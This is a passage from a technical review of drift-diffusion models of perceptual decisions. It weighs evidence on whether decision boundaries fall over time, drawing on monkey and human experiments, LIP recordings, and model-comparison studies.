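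### How well the model fitted

The fitted model explained about 99% of the variance in the monkeys' accuracy and mean response times across motion strengths, and about 96% on average for the people. It also reproduced the full distributions of response times quite well. Each observer had 12 distributions, one for correct answers and one for errors at each strength, and between zero and three of these differed significantly from the model's predictions.

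Drugowitsch and colleagues compared their model with a DDM that had a fixed boundary on evidence, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Their model had 12 more parameters for the monkeys and 11 more for the people, but it scored better for every observer, in some cases by a very large margin.

| Observer | Flexible boundary | Fixed boundary |
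|---|---|---|
| Monkey B | −809 | 26,436 |
| Monkey N | 620 | 48,006 |
| Person EH | 245 | 347 |
| Person JP | −330 | 2,755 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of falling boundaries. The fixed-boundary model had only three parameters. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted it to accuracy and mean response times, using the method of Palmer and colleagues, and then scored it on the full distributions. They explain that some of its scores are very poor because it gave a few observed trials almost zero probability. Unlike the flexible model, it had no random answers or variation in non-decision time to account for such trials. A fairer test would give both models these features, fit them to the same data, and allow drift variability, which can also produce slow errors.

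Accuracy at a single motion strength is more informative. With boundary B(t) on evidence and drift rate μ, the accuracy of decisions made at time t is

1/(1 + exp(−2B(t)μ))

If the boundary is flat, accuracy at each strength should be the same for fast and slow decisions. The monkeys' accuracy at a given strength rose briefly and then fell as decisions took longer, and the fitted boundaries predicted this closely. This is evidence against the simplest DDM with a flat boundary, though drift variability could also produce the fall.

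### Does the inferred cost show that the observers were optimal?

The cost calculation assumes that the observers behaved optimally, so the result cannot show that they did. The cost function has a free value at each moment, as does an observer's boundary, so almost any boundary will be optimal for some cost function, though the cost may have to be negative for part of the trial. The same problem arose earlier, when a constant cost was found to justify a fitted flat boundary, but here a whole curve can be adjusted instead of one number.

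The result of Malhotra and colleagues makes the problem worse. They estimated that, for the task the six people did, the best boundary on evidence is nearly flat if the only cost of watching is lost time. If so, most of the fall in the people's fitted boundaries comes from the extra cost, and the only evidence for that cost is the fall itself. It is also unclear whether these people were trying to maximise the reward rate, since their pay was fixed.

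Drugowitsch and colleagues defend the assumption in two parts. An optimal observer has to add up the evidence, weighting early and late samples equally, and they cite an earlier experiment in which monkeys did this over similar periods. The observer also has to use the best boundary, for which they say they have only indirect evidence. The theory predicts that slow decisions will be less accurate than fast ones when difficulty varies, and they found this. They write that direct confirmation "requires further work".

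This indirect evidence is weak when all strengths are pooled. A flat boundary on evidence also makes slow decisions less accurate, because more of them come from hard trials. In the first table of this section, an observer who always stops at x = 1 is right 91% of the time after half a second and 76% after two seconds. Many suboptimal boundaries would produce the same pattern.

### The check against LIP recordings

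The theory also predicts that whatever lowers the boundary in the brain should follow the same time course for weak and strong motion, because a single boundary is used for all motion strengths.

At first sight, recordings from LIP contradict the idea of a falling boundary, because firing rates reach the same level before a choice however long the decision took. But the rates also contain an urgency signal, which rises with time in neurons for both options, whatever the evidence. Suppose two groups of neurons fire at the rates

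r1 = r0 + x + u(t) and r2 = r0 − x + u(t)

where r0 is a constant and u(t) is the urgency signal. If the observer stops when either rate reaches a fixed level R, the decision ends when x reaches R − r0 − u(t) or the negative of this. A rising urgency signal and a fixed level of firing therefore have the same effect as a boundary on x that falls.

Drugowitsch and colleagues tested the prediction with recordings that Anne Churchland and others had made in 2008 from two monkeys doing a random-dot task. For each motion strength, they averaged the firing for motion towards the neurons' preferred target with the firing for motion away from it. Averaging cancels the evidence and leaves the urgency signal. This signal changed over time in the same way for all motion strengths, as predicted.

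This supports the claim that the monkeys used the same time-varying stopping rule at every motion strength. It does not show that the rule was optimal, because any signal that depends only on elapsed time would be the same at every strength, even if it rose much too fast or too slowly. Testing optimality would require comparing the size of the urgency signal with the fall in the optimal boundary. The paper does not make this comparison because converting one into the other depends on how LIP neurons represent the evidence, and there are several competing proposals.

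## Refitted motion data and the dispute over fixed boundaries

Drugowitsch and colleagues tested their falling boundary against a simple DDM without drift variability. The extended DDM, the standard model in psychology, also has fixed boundaries, but its drift variability can explain why slow decisions are less accurate. *Revisiting the evidence of collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) compared falling boundaries with this stronger model in nine data sets from people and monkeys, covering three kinds of task, and found that fixed boundaries did better overall.

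### What the refitting compared

Bornstein and Shvartsman (2015), in *Distinguishing between descriptive and rational approaches to collapsing decision bounds*, describe the three models in a commentary on the study:

- *Fixed boundaries with variability.* This is the extended DDM, whose drift rate and starting point vary from trial to trial.
- *Falling boundaries with variability.* This is the extended DDM with a boundary that can fall.
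- *Falling boundaries without variability.* This is the simple DDM with a boundary that can fall.

The falling boundary followed a Weibull function, an S-shaped curve with parameters for its starting height, final height and shape. In the main analysis, Hawkins and colleagues estimated the two heights and kept the shape the same for everyone.

To penalise extra parameters, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of trials and L is the model's maximum likelihood. The model with the lowest score is preferred. With 1,000 trials, each extra parameter adds 6.9 points to the score, compared with 2 under the Akaike criterion that Drugowitsch and colleagues used.

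| Rival to fixed boundaries with variability | People | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Falling boundaries with variability | Fixed boundaries better for most | Falling boundaries better for most |
| Falling boundaries without variability | Fixed boundaries better for a smaller majority | Evenly split |

BIC's harsher penalty doesn't explain the disagreement with Drugowitsch and colleagues. Under BIC, their flexible boundary would still beat the fixed one for participant EH, by about 54 points instead of 102. The more important difference is that their fixed-boundary model had no drift variability.

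Practice may explain the difference between people and monkeys, since the monkeys had much more of it. Falling boundaries also gave a better fit for the highly practised people in the experiment by Palmer and colleagues, while fixed boundaries gave a better fit for people in a replication by Hawkins and colleagues that left out the extensive training. *Of monkeys and men*, by several of the same researchers, adds that falling boundaries did better when the experimenter delayed the reward for a correct answer. Reward maximisation does not obviously explain this, because a person or animal that has to wait for the reward anyway gains nothing by hurrying.

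Bornstein and Shvartsman point out that the S-shaped curve may not match the best boundary, whose shape depends on the task. Frazier and Yu's boundaries fall slowly at first and then steeply, while those of Drugowitsch and colleagues fall steeply at first and then level off. Hawkins and colleagues also did not choose their data sets from tasks in which falling boundaries are optimal. They did not compare the two models that could be optimal, which are the simple DDM with fixed boundaries and the same model with boundaries calculated from Bellman's equation.

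Later comparisons also conflict. Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith (2016), in *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model*, fitted both versions to data from four new experiments in which people judged numbers of objects and two earlier ones with moving dots. BIC favoured fixed boundaries in all six. They also simulated data from each model and fitted both models to it, to see how well each could reproduce the other's data. This cross-fitting favoured fixed boundaries in five of the six. By contrast, Palestro and colleagues (2018), in *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds*, found strong evidence for collapsing boundaries in a dot task that mixed trials on which people chose when to answer with trials on which the experimenter chose.

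### How drift variability imitates a falling boundary

To see how drift variability produces slow errors, suppose the boundary is fixed at B = 1 and the noise at σ = 1. The dot motion is equally strong on every trial, but the drift rate is 2 on half the trials and 0.5 on the other half, perhaps because the observer's attention wanders.

With a drift rate of 2, decisions take 0.48 seconds on average and 2% are wrong. With a drift rate of 0.5, they take 0.92 seconds and 27% are wrong. At either drift rate, errors take as long as correct answers. But 94% of errors come from low-drift trials, compared with 43% of correct answers. Across all trials, errors therefore take 0.90 seconds on average and correct answers 0.67 seconds, even though the boundary is fixed.

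In Ratcliff's model, the drift rate at each motion strength comes from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation η. For a particular drift rate μ, the chance of reaching the correct boundary at time t is proportional to exp(μB − μ²t/2), and the chance of reaching the wrong one is proportional to exp(−μB − μ²t/2). Averaging both over the normal distribution and comparing them gives the accuracy of decisions made at time t:

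1/(1 + exp(−2Bm/(1 + η²t)))

With a falling boundary B(t) and a constant drift rate μ, accuracy at time t is 1/(1 + exp(−2B(t)μ)). This equals the accuracy with a fixed boundary B and a drift rate that varies across trials, with mean m and standard deviation η, if μ = m and B(t) = B/(1 + η²t). If B = η = 1, variable drift with a boundary fixed at 1 gives the same accuracy as constant drift with a boundary that falls to 0.5 after one second and 0.33 after two. If η is the same at every motion strength, the same falling boundary matches accuracy at all of them. The fall in accuracy with time that Drugowitsch and colleagues found in their monkeys therefore cannot show which explanation is correct, however many trials there are.

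The distribution of response times can distinguish the two models, because a falling boundary cuts off slow decisions, while a fixed boundary with drift variability leaves a long tail of them. In the example with B = η = 1, if the dots have no overall direction, about 6% of decisions last longer than two seconds with the fixed boundary and almost none do with the falling one. In practice the contrast is weaker, because researchers can also adjust the starting height of the boundary, the drift rates and the non-decision time when fitting the models. The remaining difference depends on a small number of slow trials, which lapses of attention can also produce.

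*Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* (2026) used measured information about each trial to predict its drift rate. If variation in the evidence is the only cause of slow errors, the random part of drift variability should shrink as this information explains more of it. That part shrank in simulations but hardly changed in a large experimental data set. The study concludes that other mechanisms may contribute to the estimate of drift variability. A falling boundary could be one of them, since it also produces slow errors.

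### What fitting can recover

Researchers test a fitting method by simulating data with known parameters and checking whether the fit recovers them. Evans, Trueblood and Holmes (2020) did this for models in which caution changes during a decision, in *A parameter recovery assessment of time-variant models of decision-making*. Murrow and Holmes did it for a wider range of models, in *A parameter recovery assessment of a wide class of evidence accumulation models*. When they simulated 1,000 decisions with a boundary that changed at a constant rate, the fitted starting height and slope each explained 96% of the variance in the true values. They warn that adding features to a model makes its parameters harder to recover.

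This simulated model had no drift variability. The result shows that researchers can measure a falling boundary if they already know that the model is right. It does not show that they can distinguish a falling boundary from a fixed one with drift variability. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) reports that model selection leaned slightly towards falling boundaries even when the data came from fixed ones.

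A boundary with a completely free shape is harder still to test. *Time-varying boundaries for diffusion models of decision making and response time* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2014) cites a proof that, with a single boundary, any distribution of response times corresponds to exactly one boundary shape. Nobody has proved this for two boundaries, but a free boundary can similarly fit almost any one distribution, so the fit is informative only if the same boundary has to explain accuracy and response times at several motion strengths.

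A falling boundary can also be a sign of a different process, because a race between independent counters acts like a single accumulator whose boundary falls. Zhang and colleagues explain that if each piece of evidence adds one to the count for "left" or "right", the equivalent boundary falls by one at every step.

Another problem is specific to moving dots. Smith and Lilburn (2020), in *Vision for the blind*, argue that people need about 400 milliseconds to average the dots' motion, so the evidence builds up gradually, whereas most models assume that it arrives at full strength from the start. They reanalysed a study in which 17 teams examined 14 pairs of conditions and had to infer whether the experimenters had changed the difficulty of the task, the balance between left and right, or the instructions about speed.

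In that study, the full diffusion model was right 73% of the time. This rose to as much as 93% when Smith and Lilburn ignored false reports of a change in non-decision time. Some teams also attributed part of the effect of the speed instructions to a change in difficulty. A model with gradually increasing evidence fitted the data better and gave more meaningful estimates.

The same mistake could affect the estimated shape of a boundary, although the teams were not looking for falling boundaries. If evidence is actually weak at first, there will be few early decisions. A model that assumes full-strength evidence from the start could explain this with a boundary that is high early on and then falls.

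The DDM can fit decisions well even if people do not add up evidence. *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* compared it with two other strategies: waiting for one extreme sample, and relying on one sample and ignoring the rest. Both can imitate the DDM because researchers cannot measure the signal-to-noise ratio of motion evidence directly. They estimate it when they fit the model, so it can take whatever value the strategy needs.

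A small increase in drift rate can be enough for an observer who doesn't accumulate evidence to match a DDM observer. With μ = σ = B = 1, a DDM observer is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. An observer who sees the same evidence in 50-millisecond samples and waits for one extreme enough to be right 88% of the time would take more than 20 minutes on average. With a drift rate 1.9 times as high, waiting for an extreme sample would give the same accuracy and mean time as the DDM. An experimenter who doesn't know how good each sample is therefore can't tell the two observers apart by accuracy and mean time alone.

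The urgency gating model also casts doubt on whether people accumulate evidence. In this model, a signal that grows with time multiplies the incoming evidence. *Discriminating evidence accumulation from urgency signals in speeded decision making* (Hawkins, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2015) compared it with an accumulation model on two data sets, and each model fit one of them better.

### How much reward a flat boundary loses

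Even if people do use fixed boundaries, their decisions may be close to optimal. Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) calculated how much reward a person loses by keeping the boundary fixed when the optimal boundary changes with time, in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*.

In their task, a person watches two flickering stimuli and decides which flashes more often. A correct answer earns 1,000 points and an error loses 500. The person also loses points for each extra observation, up to a total of 500 after 30 observations, when the trial ends. In one version, the loss per observation grows during the trial, so the best boundary falls. In the other, it shrinks, so the best boundary rises before dropping at the deadline. Every trial lasts the same time no matter when the person answers, so maximising points also maximises the reward rate.

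Boehm and colleagues found the best policy for each of 201 combinations of flash rates and used simulations to compare it with the best flat boundary. The flat boundary earned at least 95% of the maximum in 85% of the combinations when costs rose, and in 95% when costs fell. These figures hardly changed when the person was unsure of the flash rates. The loss from using a flat boundary was largest when costs rose and the task was hard, but it disappeared when the task was so hard that guessing was best.

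They kept the difficulty the same on every trial, so these results don't cover mixed motion strengths. But a flat boundary also loses little in the mixture of 70% and 50% trials from Malhotra and colleagues, where the best boundary falls from a lead of 4 to zero. Solving Bellman's equation for this case gives a maximum of about 4.54 correct answers per 1,000 observations. A flat boundary at a lead of 3 earns about 4.52, or 99.6% of the maximum.

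A person who keeps a flat boundary at a good height therefore does almost as well as possible, even though the boundary should in theory fall to zero. Finding that the extended DDM fits such a person best doesn't show that they are bad at earning rewards. Reward alone also gives people little reason to learn a falling boundary, because the extra earnings would be hard to notice. If people's boundaries do fall steeply, there is probably some other penalty for taking time, or people did not learn those boundaries by maximising reward.

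### An experiment that raised the cost of time

Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, changed the cost of time instead of inferring it from behaviour. Four people judged moving dots at six motion strengths, mixed at random. A correct answer earned a point and an error lost one, so guessing earned nothing on average. A display showed participants their points per minute, which they were told to maximise.

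After training and ten baseline sessions, Kira and colleagues secretly set a deadline on a random half of the trials in the next 20 sessions. If the person had not answered by then, the trial stopped as if they had looked away from the centre of the screen. They lost time but no points. The researchers chose each person's deadlines so that about 10% of trials would end this way if they responded as they had at baseline. The last ten sessions had no deadlines.

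The risk of cancellation rises and then falls within a trial. It falls because a trial that has lasted a long time probably has no deadline. For participant A, the risk peaks at about 0.56 per second, roughly 1.5 seconds after the dots appear, and is below 0.1 per second after 2.6 seconds. Frazier and Yu's proof that boundaries never widen assumes that the risk does not fall, so it doesn't apply here. Kira and colleagues therefore used dynamic programming to find each person's best policy.

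All four people became faster, and their accuracy fell slightly. Mean response times dropped by 34% when the dots had no overall direction, but by only 9% at the highest motion strength. Fewer than 5% of trials reached a deadline. Three of the four people were already 15 to 40% faster in the first session with deadlines, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. People generally answered faster just after a cancellation, then gradually slowed again.

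To infer the boundaries, Kira and colleagues worked forward from the start of the decision in half-millisecond steps. At each step, they calculated the distribution of accumulated evidence at every motion strength, then placed the boundary where it would end the observed share of decisions. The method has only three free parameters: sensitivity to motion, and the mean and spread of non-decision time. In simulations, it recovered flat, falling and wavy boundaries.

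The inferred boundaries fell during each trial. They were also lower after the deadlines began, and this accounted for almost all of the increase in speed. Closer attention could also speed up decisions by reducing noise, but it would slow them when the dots have no overall direction, because then only noise moves the evidence towards a boundary. When the deadlines ended, three people raised their boundaries almost to their original height, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole change.

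The four people earned about 99% of the maximum points per minute both before and after the deadlines began. Simulations showed that three of them would have earned less if they had kept their old boundaries. The best boundaries were similar for all four people, but the inferred ones had a different shape for each person. For three of the four, stretching or shrinking their own earlier boundary explained their later behaviour better than doing the same with anyone else's. If several shapes can all earn 99% of the maximum, the reward hardly depends on the shape, so earning that much is little evidence that people's boundaries had the best shape.

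The model that Kira and colleagues fitted has no drift variability, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the boundary falls within a trial. A fixed boundary with drift variability produces the same accuracy as a boundary that falls as B/(1 + η²t) without it, and lowering the fixed boundary lowers this whole curve in proportion. The larger gain in speed for weak motion doesn't settle the question either, because lowering a fixed boundary can also produce it. With a sensitivity to motion of 16 and a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds, close to the fitted values for two of the participants, lowering a fixed boundary from 1 to 0.75 would shorten mean response times by 34% when the motion has no overall direction and by 7% at the highest motion strength, almost exactly as observed.

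The experiment is much better evidence that people lower their boundaries when slow decisions lose them more reward than that boundaries fall within a trial. Fitting the extended DDM to the same sessions would show how much of the apparent fall within a trial remains once drift rates can vary. Recordings from neurons that represent the accumulated evidence could help settle whether the remaining fall is real.

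## Tasks that show the accumulated evidence

An experimenter who shows moving dots knows how strong the motion is, but not what evidence reached the observer's accumulator on a particular trial. Researchers therefore infer the boundary from choices and response times, and can mistake a fixed boundary with drift variability for a falling one. This problem is much smaller if the evidence consists of separate cues on a screen. The experimenter can then add up the cues a person saw before answering, and the total shows where the boundary was. The main remaining uncertainty is non-decision time, because the last cue or two may appear after the person has already decided.

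### A game with arrows

In *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* (2017), Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues tested their theory of mixed difficulties in six experiments with 24 people each. In the first, a Pacman figure stops at a fork, with money on either the upper or lower path. An arrow pointing up or down flashes every 200 milliseconds until the player chooses a path. Each arrow points towards the money 70% of the time in easy games and 50% of the time in difficult games, where the arrows are therefore uninformative. A picture of an elephant or a penguin tells the player which kind of game it is. Mixed games contain both kinds of trial in random order, with the animal hidden behind a wall.

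Each game lasted four or five minutes. The next fork came 3 seconds after a correct answer and 10 seconds after an error. Players earned about 2 cents for each correct answer, and the top earner also won about $25.

The reward rate is highest when players guess at once in difficult games and answer at a constant lead of 3 arrows in easy ones. In mixed games, the best boundary starts about as high as in easy games and falls to zero. Malhotra and colleagues chose 50% arrows for the difficult games because mixing these with easy games makes the best boundary fall most steeply, so a fall would be easiest to detect.

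To find each player's boundary, the researchers estimated how the chance of answering after each arrow depended on the lead and the number of arrows so far. The boundary is the line along which a player is equally likely to answer or wait. They excluded the final arrows that did not predict the player's choice, which meant only the last arrow for 21 of the 24 players. For mixed games, they used only the trials with 70% arrows, to compare them directly with easy games.

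As predicted, the boundary fell more steeply in mixed games than in easy ones. The next four experiments replaced the arrows with striped patches that appeared to the left or right of the centre and indicated the correct answer 72% or 50% of the time. The table gives the extra steepness in mixed games as an angle. At 45 degrees, the lead needed to decide would fall by one cue for every cue seen.

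| Experiment | Time between cues | Wait after a correct answer | Wait after an error | Extra fall in mixed games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 ms | 3 s | 10 s | 16° |
| 2a | 200 ms | 3.3 s | 10 s | 16° |
| 2b | 50 ms | 0.8 s | 2.5 s | 12° |
| 2c | 200 ms | 10 s | 10 s | 18° |
| 2d | 50 ms | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 7°, not significant |

Players departed from the best policy in two ways. They lowered their boundaries in easy games too, where a constant boundary is best. They also adjusted to the length of the wait after a correct answer, which does not affect the best boundary if the wait after an error stays the same. In easy games with 200-millisecond cues, players watched an average of 5.8 cues when the wait after a correct answer was short and 4.0 when it was long.

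Lowering the boundary in easy games is a mistake, but it only slightly reduces the rate of correct answers. In the first experiment, the boundary sloped down at about 11 degrees, or one arrow of lead for every five arrows seen. A constant boundary at a lead of 3 yields about 11.6 correct answers per minute in that game. A boundary that starts at a lead of 4 and falls at the players' average rate yields about 11.3, or 98% as many.

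Malhotra and colleagues calculated the reward for every combination of starting height and slope, and found that most players had chosen combinations that earned close to the maximum. Reward drops quickly if the boundary rises during a trial but slowly if it falls. In an easy game, the lead grows by only 0.4 per arrow on average, so it takes a long time to reach a boundary that rises nearly as fast. A player who is unsure of the best slope should therefore err towards a falling boundary. This would explain the players' behaviour, but so would the simpler explanation that people find watching more tiresome the longer it lasts.

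The sixth experiment helps to distinguish these accounts. It mixed cues that were correct 90% of the time with cues that were correct 60% of the time, a mixture for which the best boundary rises slightly. When every trial used the 60% cues, players lowered their boundaries by about 20 degrees. On trials with the 60% cues in mixed games, they lowered them by about 10 degrees less, and a model without any effect of time described the mixed games better. The boundaries did not rise, but the difference between the games was in the direction expected from the best boundaries, and an urgency signal that grows in the same way in every game would not produce it.

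### A pigeon whose position is the evidence

Players of the arrow game had to keep count themselves. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, used a task that removes the need to do this. A pigeon starts in the middle of the screen and takes a random step every 200 milliseconds, with a slight tendency to move towards one of two piles of seeds. The person presses a key to say which pile the pigeon is heading for. The pigeon's position is the sum of its steps, so it shows the accumulated evidence x.

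Each block of trials lasts 600 steps, and each trial uses one step to start plus the steps the person watches. Kalburge and colleagues measured the boundary on every trial as the pigeon's distance from the centre at the time of the decision, where 1 is the edge of the screen. They subtracted a non-decision time of up to four steps and used simulations to correct for biases in very short trials. They ran three versions of the task online, with 60 people in each.

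In the first version, a correct answer always earned one coin, but the penalty for an error changed between blocks. There was no penalty in the first block, a loss of four coins in the second and a loss of 30 steps in the third. The steps had a mean μ of 0.05 towards the correct pile and a standard deviation σ of 0.15. In the second block, a guess loses 1.5 coins on average, and answering gains coins on average only if the chosen side has more than an 80% probability of being correct. The log odds at a distance x from the centre are 2μx/σ², so the pigeon has to be about 0.31 from the centre to reach 80%.

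People raised their boundaries by a median of 0.08 from the first block to the second, as the reward-maximising rule requires. They made no consistent change from the second block to the third, where the reward hardly depended on the boundary's height. People who were cautious in one block also tended to be cautious in the next, with rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.63. This fits the idea that people start each task with a default level of caution and adjust it somewhat.

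Boundaries in the second block fell only very slightly over time. They varied from trial to trial about as much as the measurements would if each person had used one fixed boundary. Every trial in this block was equally hard, which makes a flat boundary best, so people's boundaries were close to optimal.

The same group also saw blocks in which the mean step was 0.15 instead of 0.05. A given distance from the centre then corresponds to three times the log odds, so a belief of 80% requires a distance of only 0.10. People did use lower boundaries for the stronger pigeon, even when Kalburge and colleagues compared decisions that took equally long. A single falling boundary therefore cannot explain the difference. It would also be lower for the weaker pigeon, because those decisions take longer.

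In the second version, the strong and weak pigeons appeared in random order. People used the same boundary for both, and it hardly fell with time. Kalburge and colleagues calculated that a person who recognised the strength immediately would earn most by setting a higher boundary for the stronger pigeon, because being accurate takes fewer steps with that pigeon. Malhotra and colleagues describe a model by Deneve with a similar result, in which the observer estimates the strength during the trial and adjusts the boundary to match.

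But this benchmark is too demanding, because people cannot recognise the strength immediately and have to infer it from the pigeon's position and the time. If both strengths are equally common, a pigeon at 0.3 supports a belief of 92% after one step, 84% after five and 80% after ten, so a flat boundary on position is already a falling boundary on belief. Even the weak pigeon is fairly informative, so the flat boundaries may be close to the best available. Kalburge and colleagues did not calculate the best boundary for an observer who has to infer the strength. eLife's editorial assessment of *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* also called for a deeper comparison with an ideal observer.

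### Rewards and evidence that change during a decision

Conditions can also change within a trial. In *Normative decision rules in changing environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2022) used Bellman's equation to find the best boundary when the observer knows that the reward will change half a second into the trial.

Suppose a correct answer pays 3 units at first and 8 after the change, and watching costs 1 unit per second. Even an observer who is already certain should wait, because waiting raises the payment by 5 units and half a second of delay costs less than 3, including the reward the observer could be earning on other trials. No amount of evidence justifies an answer before the reward rises, so the best boundary is infinite until then.

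If the reward instead drops sharply, the boundary falls to zero just before the change, and the observer answers with whatever evidence is available. If the drop is smaller, an observer whose evidence is still balanced afterwards should keep gathering more. The boundary then falls as the drop approaches and rises again afterwards, because there is no longer any reason to rush. Barendregt and colleagues found five patterns in all, several of which neither a flat nor a steadily falling boundary can reproduce.

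The boundary rises and falls because the observer anticipates the change in reward. When the reward switched at unpredictable times and the observer had to infer its current value from a separate stream of evidence, the boundary followed the expected reward. Changes in the strength of the evidence also produced simpler boundaries. If the strength changes once, at a known time, the best boundary moves in only one direction.

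The third version of the pigeon task tested a change of this last kind. The mean step doubled or halved partway through each trial, and an on-screen timer counted down to the change. Kalburge and colleagues set the change at roughly each person's typical response time, so that about half the decisions came before it. When the evidence improves, people should raise their boundaries at the change, because each further step is now more informative. When it gets worse, people with high boundaries should lower them, but people with very low boundaries should raise them slightly, because they have been answering on almost no evidence.

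People's adjustments tended to go in the direction that would increase their reward, but only weakly. The rank correlation between the size of the adjustment and the reward at stake was 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse. After the change, boundaries were higher when the evidence had improved than when it had got worse. Observers who follow the best policy can also prepare for a change, but people showed no sign of doing so. Before the change, they used the same boundaries as in blocks where no change was coming.

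Barendregt and colleagues tested their theory on existing data from the tokens task, in which 15 tokens jump one at a time from a central circle to one of two targets at random. People have to predict which target will end up with more tokens. After five jumps, a target with a three-token lead has an 83% chance of winning. After eleven jumps, the same lead gives it a 94% chance, because fewer tokens are left to reverse it. Tokens jump every 200 milliseconds until the person answers, and then the rest jump every 170 milliseconds in the slow version and every 20 milliseconds in the fast one. Answering early therefore saves time, especially in the fast version.

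Three models were fitted to the response times of 20 people: one with the best boundary and added noise, one with a constant boundary, and an urgency-gating model with a falling boundary. The model with the best boundary described most people better than the other two in both versions of the task. For most of these people, the fitted boundary went up and down during the trial, often starting at infinity so that they never answered after only the first few tokens.

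This is weaker evidence of optimality than it seems, because the value of a correct answer and the cost of watching were free parameters for each person. The cost function that Drugowitsch and colleagues inferred from dot-motion data has a similar problem, although two parameters constrain the boundary much more than a whole cost function does. The fitted values also differed between the slow and fast versions, even though the experimenters had not changed the rewards. An infinite boundary early in the trial may only mean that people habitually wait for a few tokens before they consider an answer.

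Barendregt and colleagues also tested whether such complicated boundaries would help imperfect observers, by adding noise to simulated observers' beliefs and response times. The best boundary kept its advantage when the reward rose during the trial, because an infinite boundary prevents noise from triggering early answers. When the reward fell, all three models earned about the same, so an experiment with a falling reward would be a poor way to tell them apart.

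### When the right answer can change

In all these tasks, the correct answer stays the same throughout a trial, so old evidence is as useful as new evidence. This is not true if the source of the evidence can switch during a trial. Glaze, Kable and Gold derived the best way to combine evidence in that case in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (2015).

Suppose there is a probability H that the source switches between one sample and the next. An observer with belief g that the source was "right" a moment ago should now hold a belief of

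g(1 − H) + (1 − g)H

before looking at the next sample. If H is 0.1, a belief of 60% drops to 58%, a belief of 99% drops to 89%, and complete certainty drops to 90%. The next sample then updates this reduced belief in the usual way. Weak beliefs lose a fixed share of their log odds at every step, as in a leaky accumulator. Strong beliefs run into a ceiling, which stops them growing but does not end the decision. If H is zero, nothing fades and the rule is Wald's running sum.

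Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2016), in *Stochastic Models of Evidence Accumulation in Changing Environments*, analysed the version in continuous time. If L is the log odds and the source switches at an average rate of λ per second,

dL = (2μ/σ²)dx − 2λ sinh(L)dt

The first term is the DDM's accumulation of evidence, and the second pulls L back towards zero. While the source stays the same, L settles around the level where the two terms balance, sinh(L) = μ²/(λσ²). With μ = σ = 1 and a switch every five seconds on average, that level is about 2.3, so the observer stays around 91% sure of the direction however long the motion continues that way.

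A perfect accumulator does much worse in this situation. After five seconds of rightward motion, its log odds are 10 on average. If the motion reverses, the accumulator needs another five seconds on average to return to even odds. An observer who discounts old evidence starts from log odds of 2.3 and, ignoring noise, returns to even odds in about 0.9 seconds. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues found that the accuracy of perfect accumulation eventually falls as viewing time increases, while the accuracy of the best observer levels off.

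A leak can therefore be useful. The network of two accumulators described earlier did best when inhibition exactly cancelled its leak, but this holds only if the source never changes. If the source can change, a network with a stronger leak does better. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues found that a constant leak can come very close to the best accuracy. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task*, add that the leak has to match both the strength of the evidence and the rate of switching quite precisely. In their task, the observer hears clicks in both ears and has to say which side currently has the higher rate. Each click changes the log odds by ln(λhigh/λlow), the same weight as a spike from one of two MT pools, so the rule also applies to evidence from irregular spikes.

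Glaze and colleagues tested the theory with both visible and hidden evidence. In the visible task, 48 people saw a star on each trial and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The chance that the source triangle switched between trials ranged from 5% to 95% across blocks. People adapted only partly to these rates. When the true rate changed by 10 percentage points, the rate that best explained their choices changed by only about 4. They behaved as if rare switches were more common, and frequent ones less common, than they were.

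In the hidden task, 13 people watched moving dots that reversed direction either once every ten seconds or twice a second on average, and reported the final direction. The rates that best explained their choices were about 0.37 and 1.13 per second, so people again underestimated the difference between the two rates. With weak motion and rare reversals, only 7% of their answers were correct when the display ended within 0.3 seconds of a reversal, because they were still relying on the old direction. With frequent reversals, 40% were correct. When more time had passed since the last reversal, accuracy was higher with rare reversals (84%) than with frequent ones (70%). The theory predicts this trade-off. In both tasks, the full model also described most people's choices better than a simple leaky accumulator did.

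### From visible to hidden evidence

These two tasks are the best evidence here that results from visible cues carry over to evidence that exists only in the brain. People made the same kind of adjustment and the same kind of mistake in both. But the experimenters decided when each display ended in the dots task, so it tested how people combine evidence and not how they set boundaries.

The evidence about boundaries is less direct. When Malhotra and colleagues sped up the cues to one every 50 milliseconds, average decision times in the easy and mixed games fell to between 0.24 and 0.42 seconds, which is fast even for a perceptual choice. In one of the two fast experiments, the boundary still fell more steeply in mixed games, but the difference was not significant in the other. Fast cues also make boundaries harder to measure, because a 100-millisecond error in the non-decision time adds or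 removes two cues instead of at most one.

Visible cues also make the problem easier. Malhotra and colleagues told players how reliable the cues were, and a player can follow an explicit rule such as "answer when one side is three ahead". Observers of moving dots have to learn from experience how reliable their neurons are, and they cannot count spikes. So even if people come close to the best boundary with arrows, they may not with dots.

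Failures are more informative than successes. The pigeon task almost entirely removes sensory noise and the work of adding up evidence, yet people's boundaries still differed widely, and people did not prepare for changes that a timer announced. Noisy neurons therefore cannot be the main reason for these departures from the best policy, which must come from how people choose a stopping rule. People who choose poorly when they can see the evidence will probably not do better when it is hidden.

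The results with visible cues may also seem to conflict with the refitted motion data, which mostly favoured fixed boundaries in people, but Malhotra and colleagues point out that the tasks differed in more than the display. Most of the refitted experiments did not pay people for performance, and they mixed several difficulties for which nobody had calculated the best boundary. A direct test would give the same people both arrows and moving dots, with the same pay and the same mixture of informative and uninformative trials, and compare how far their boundaries fall in each.

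## Recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys

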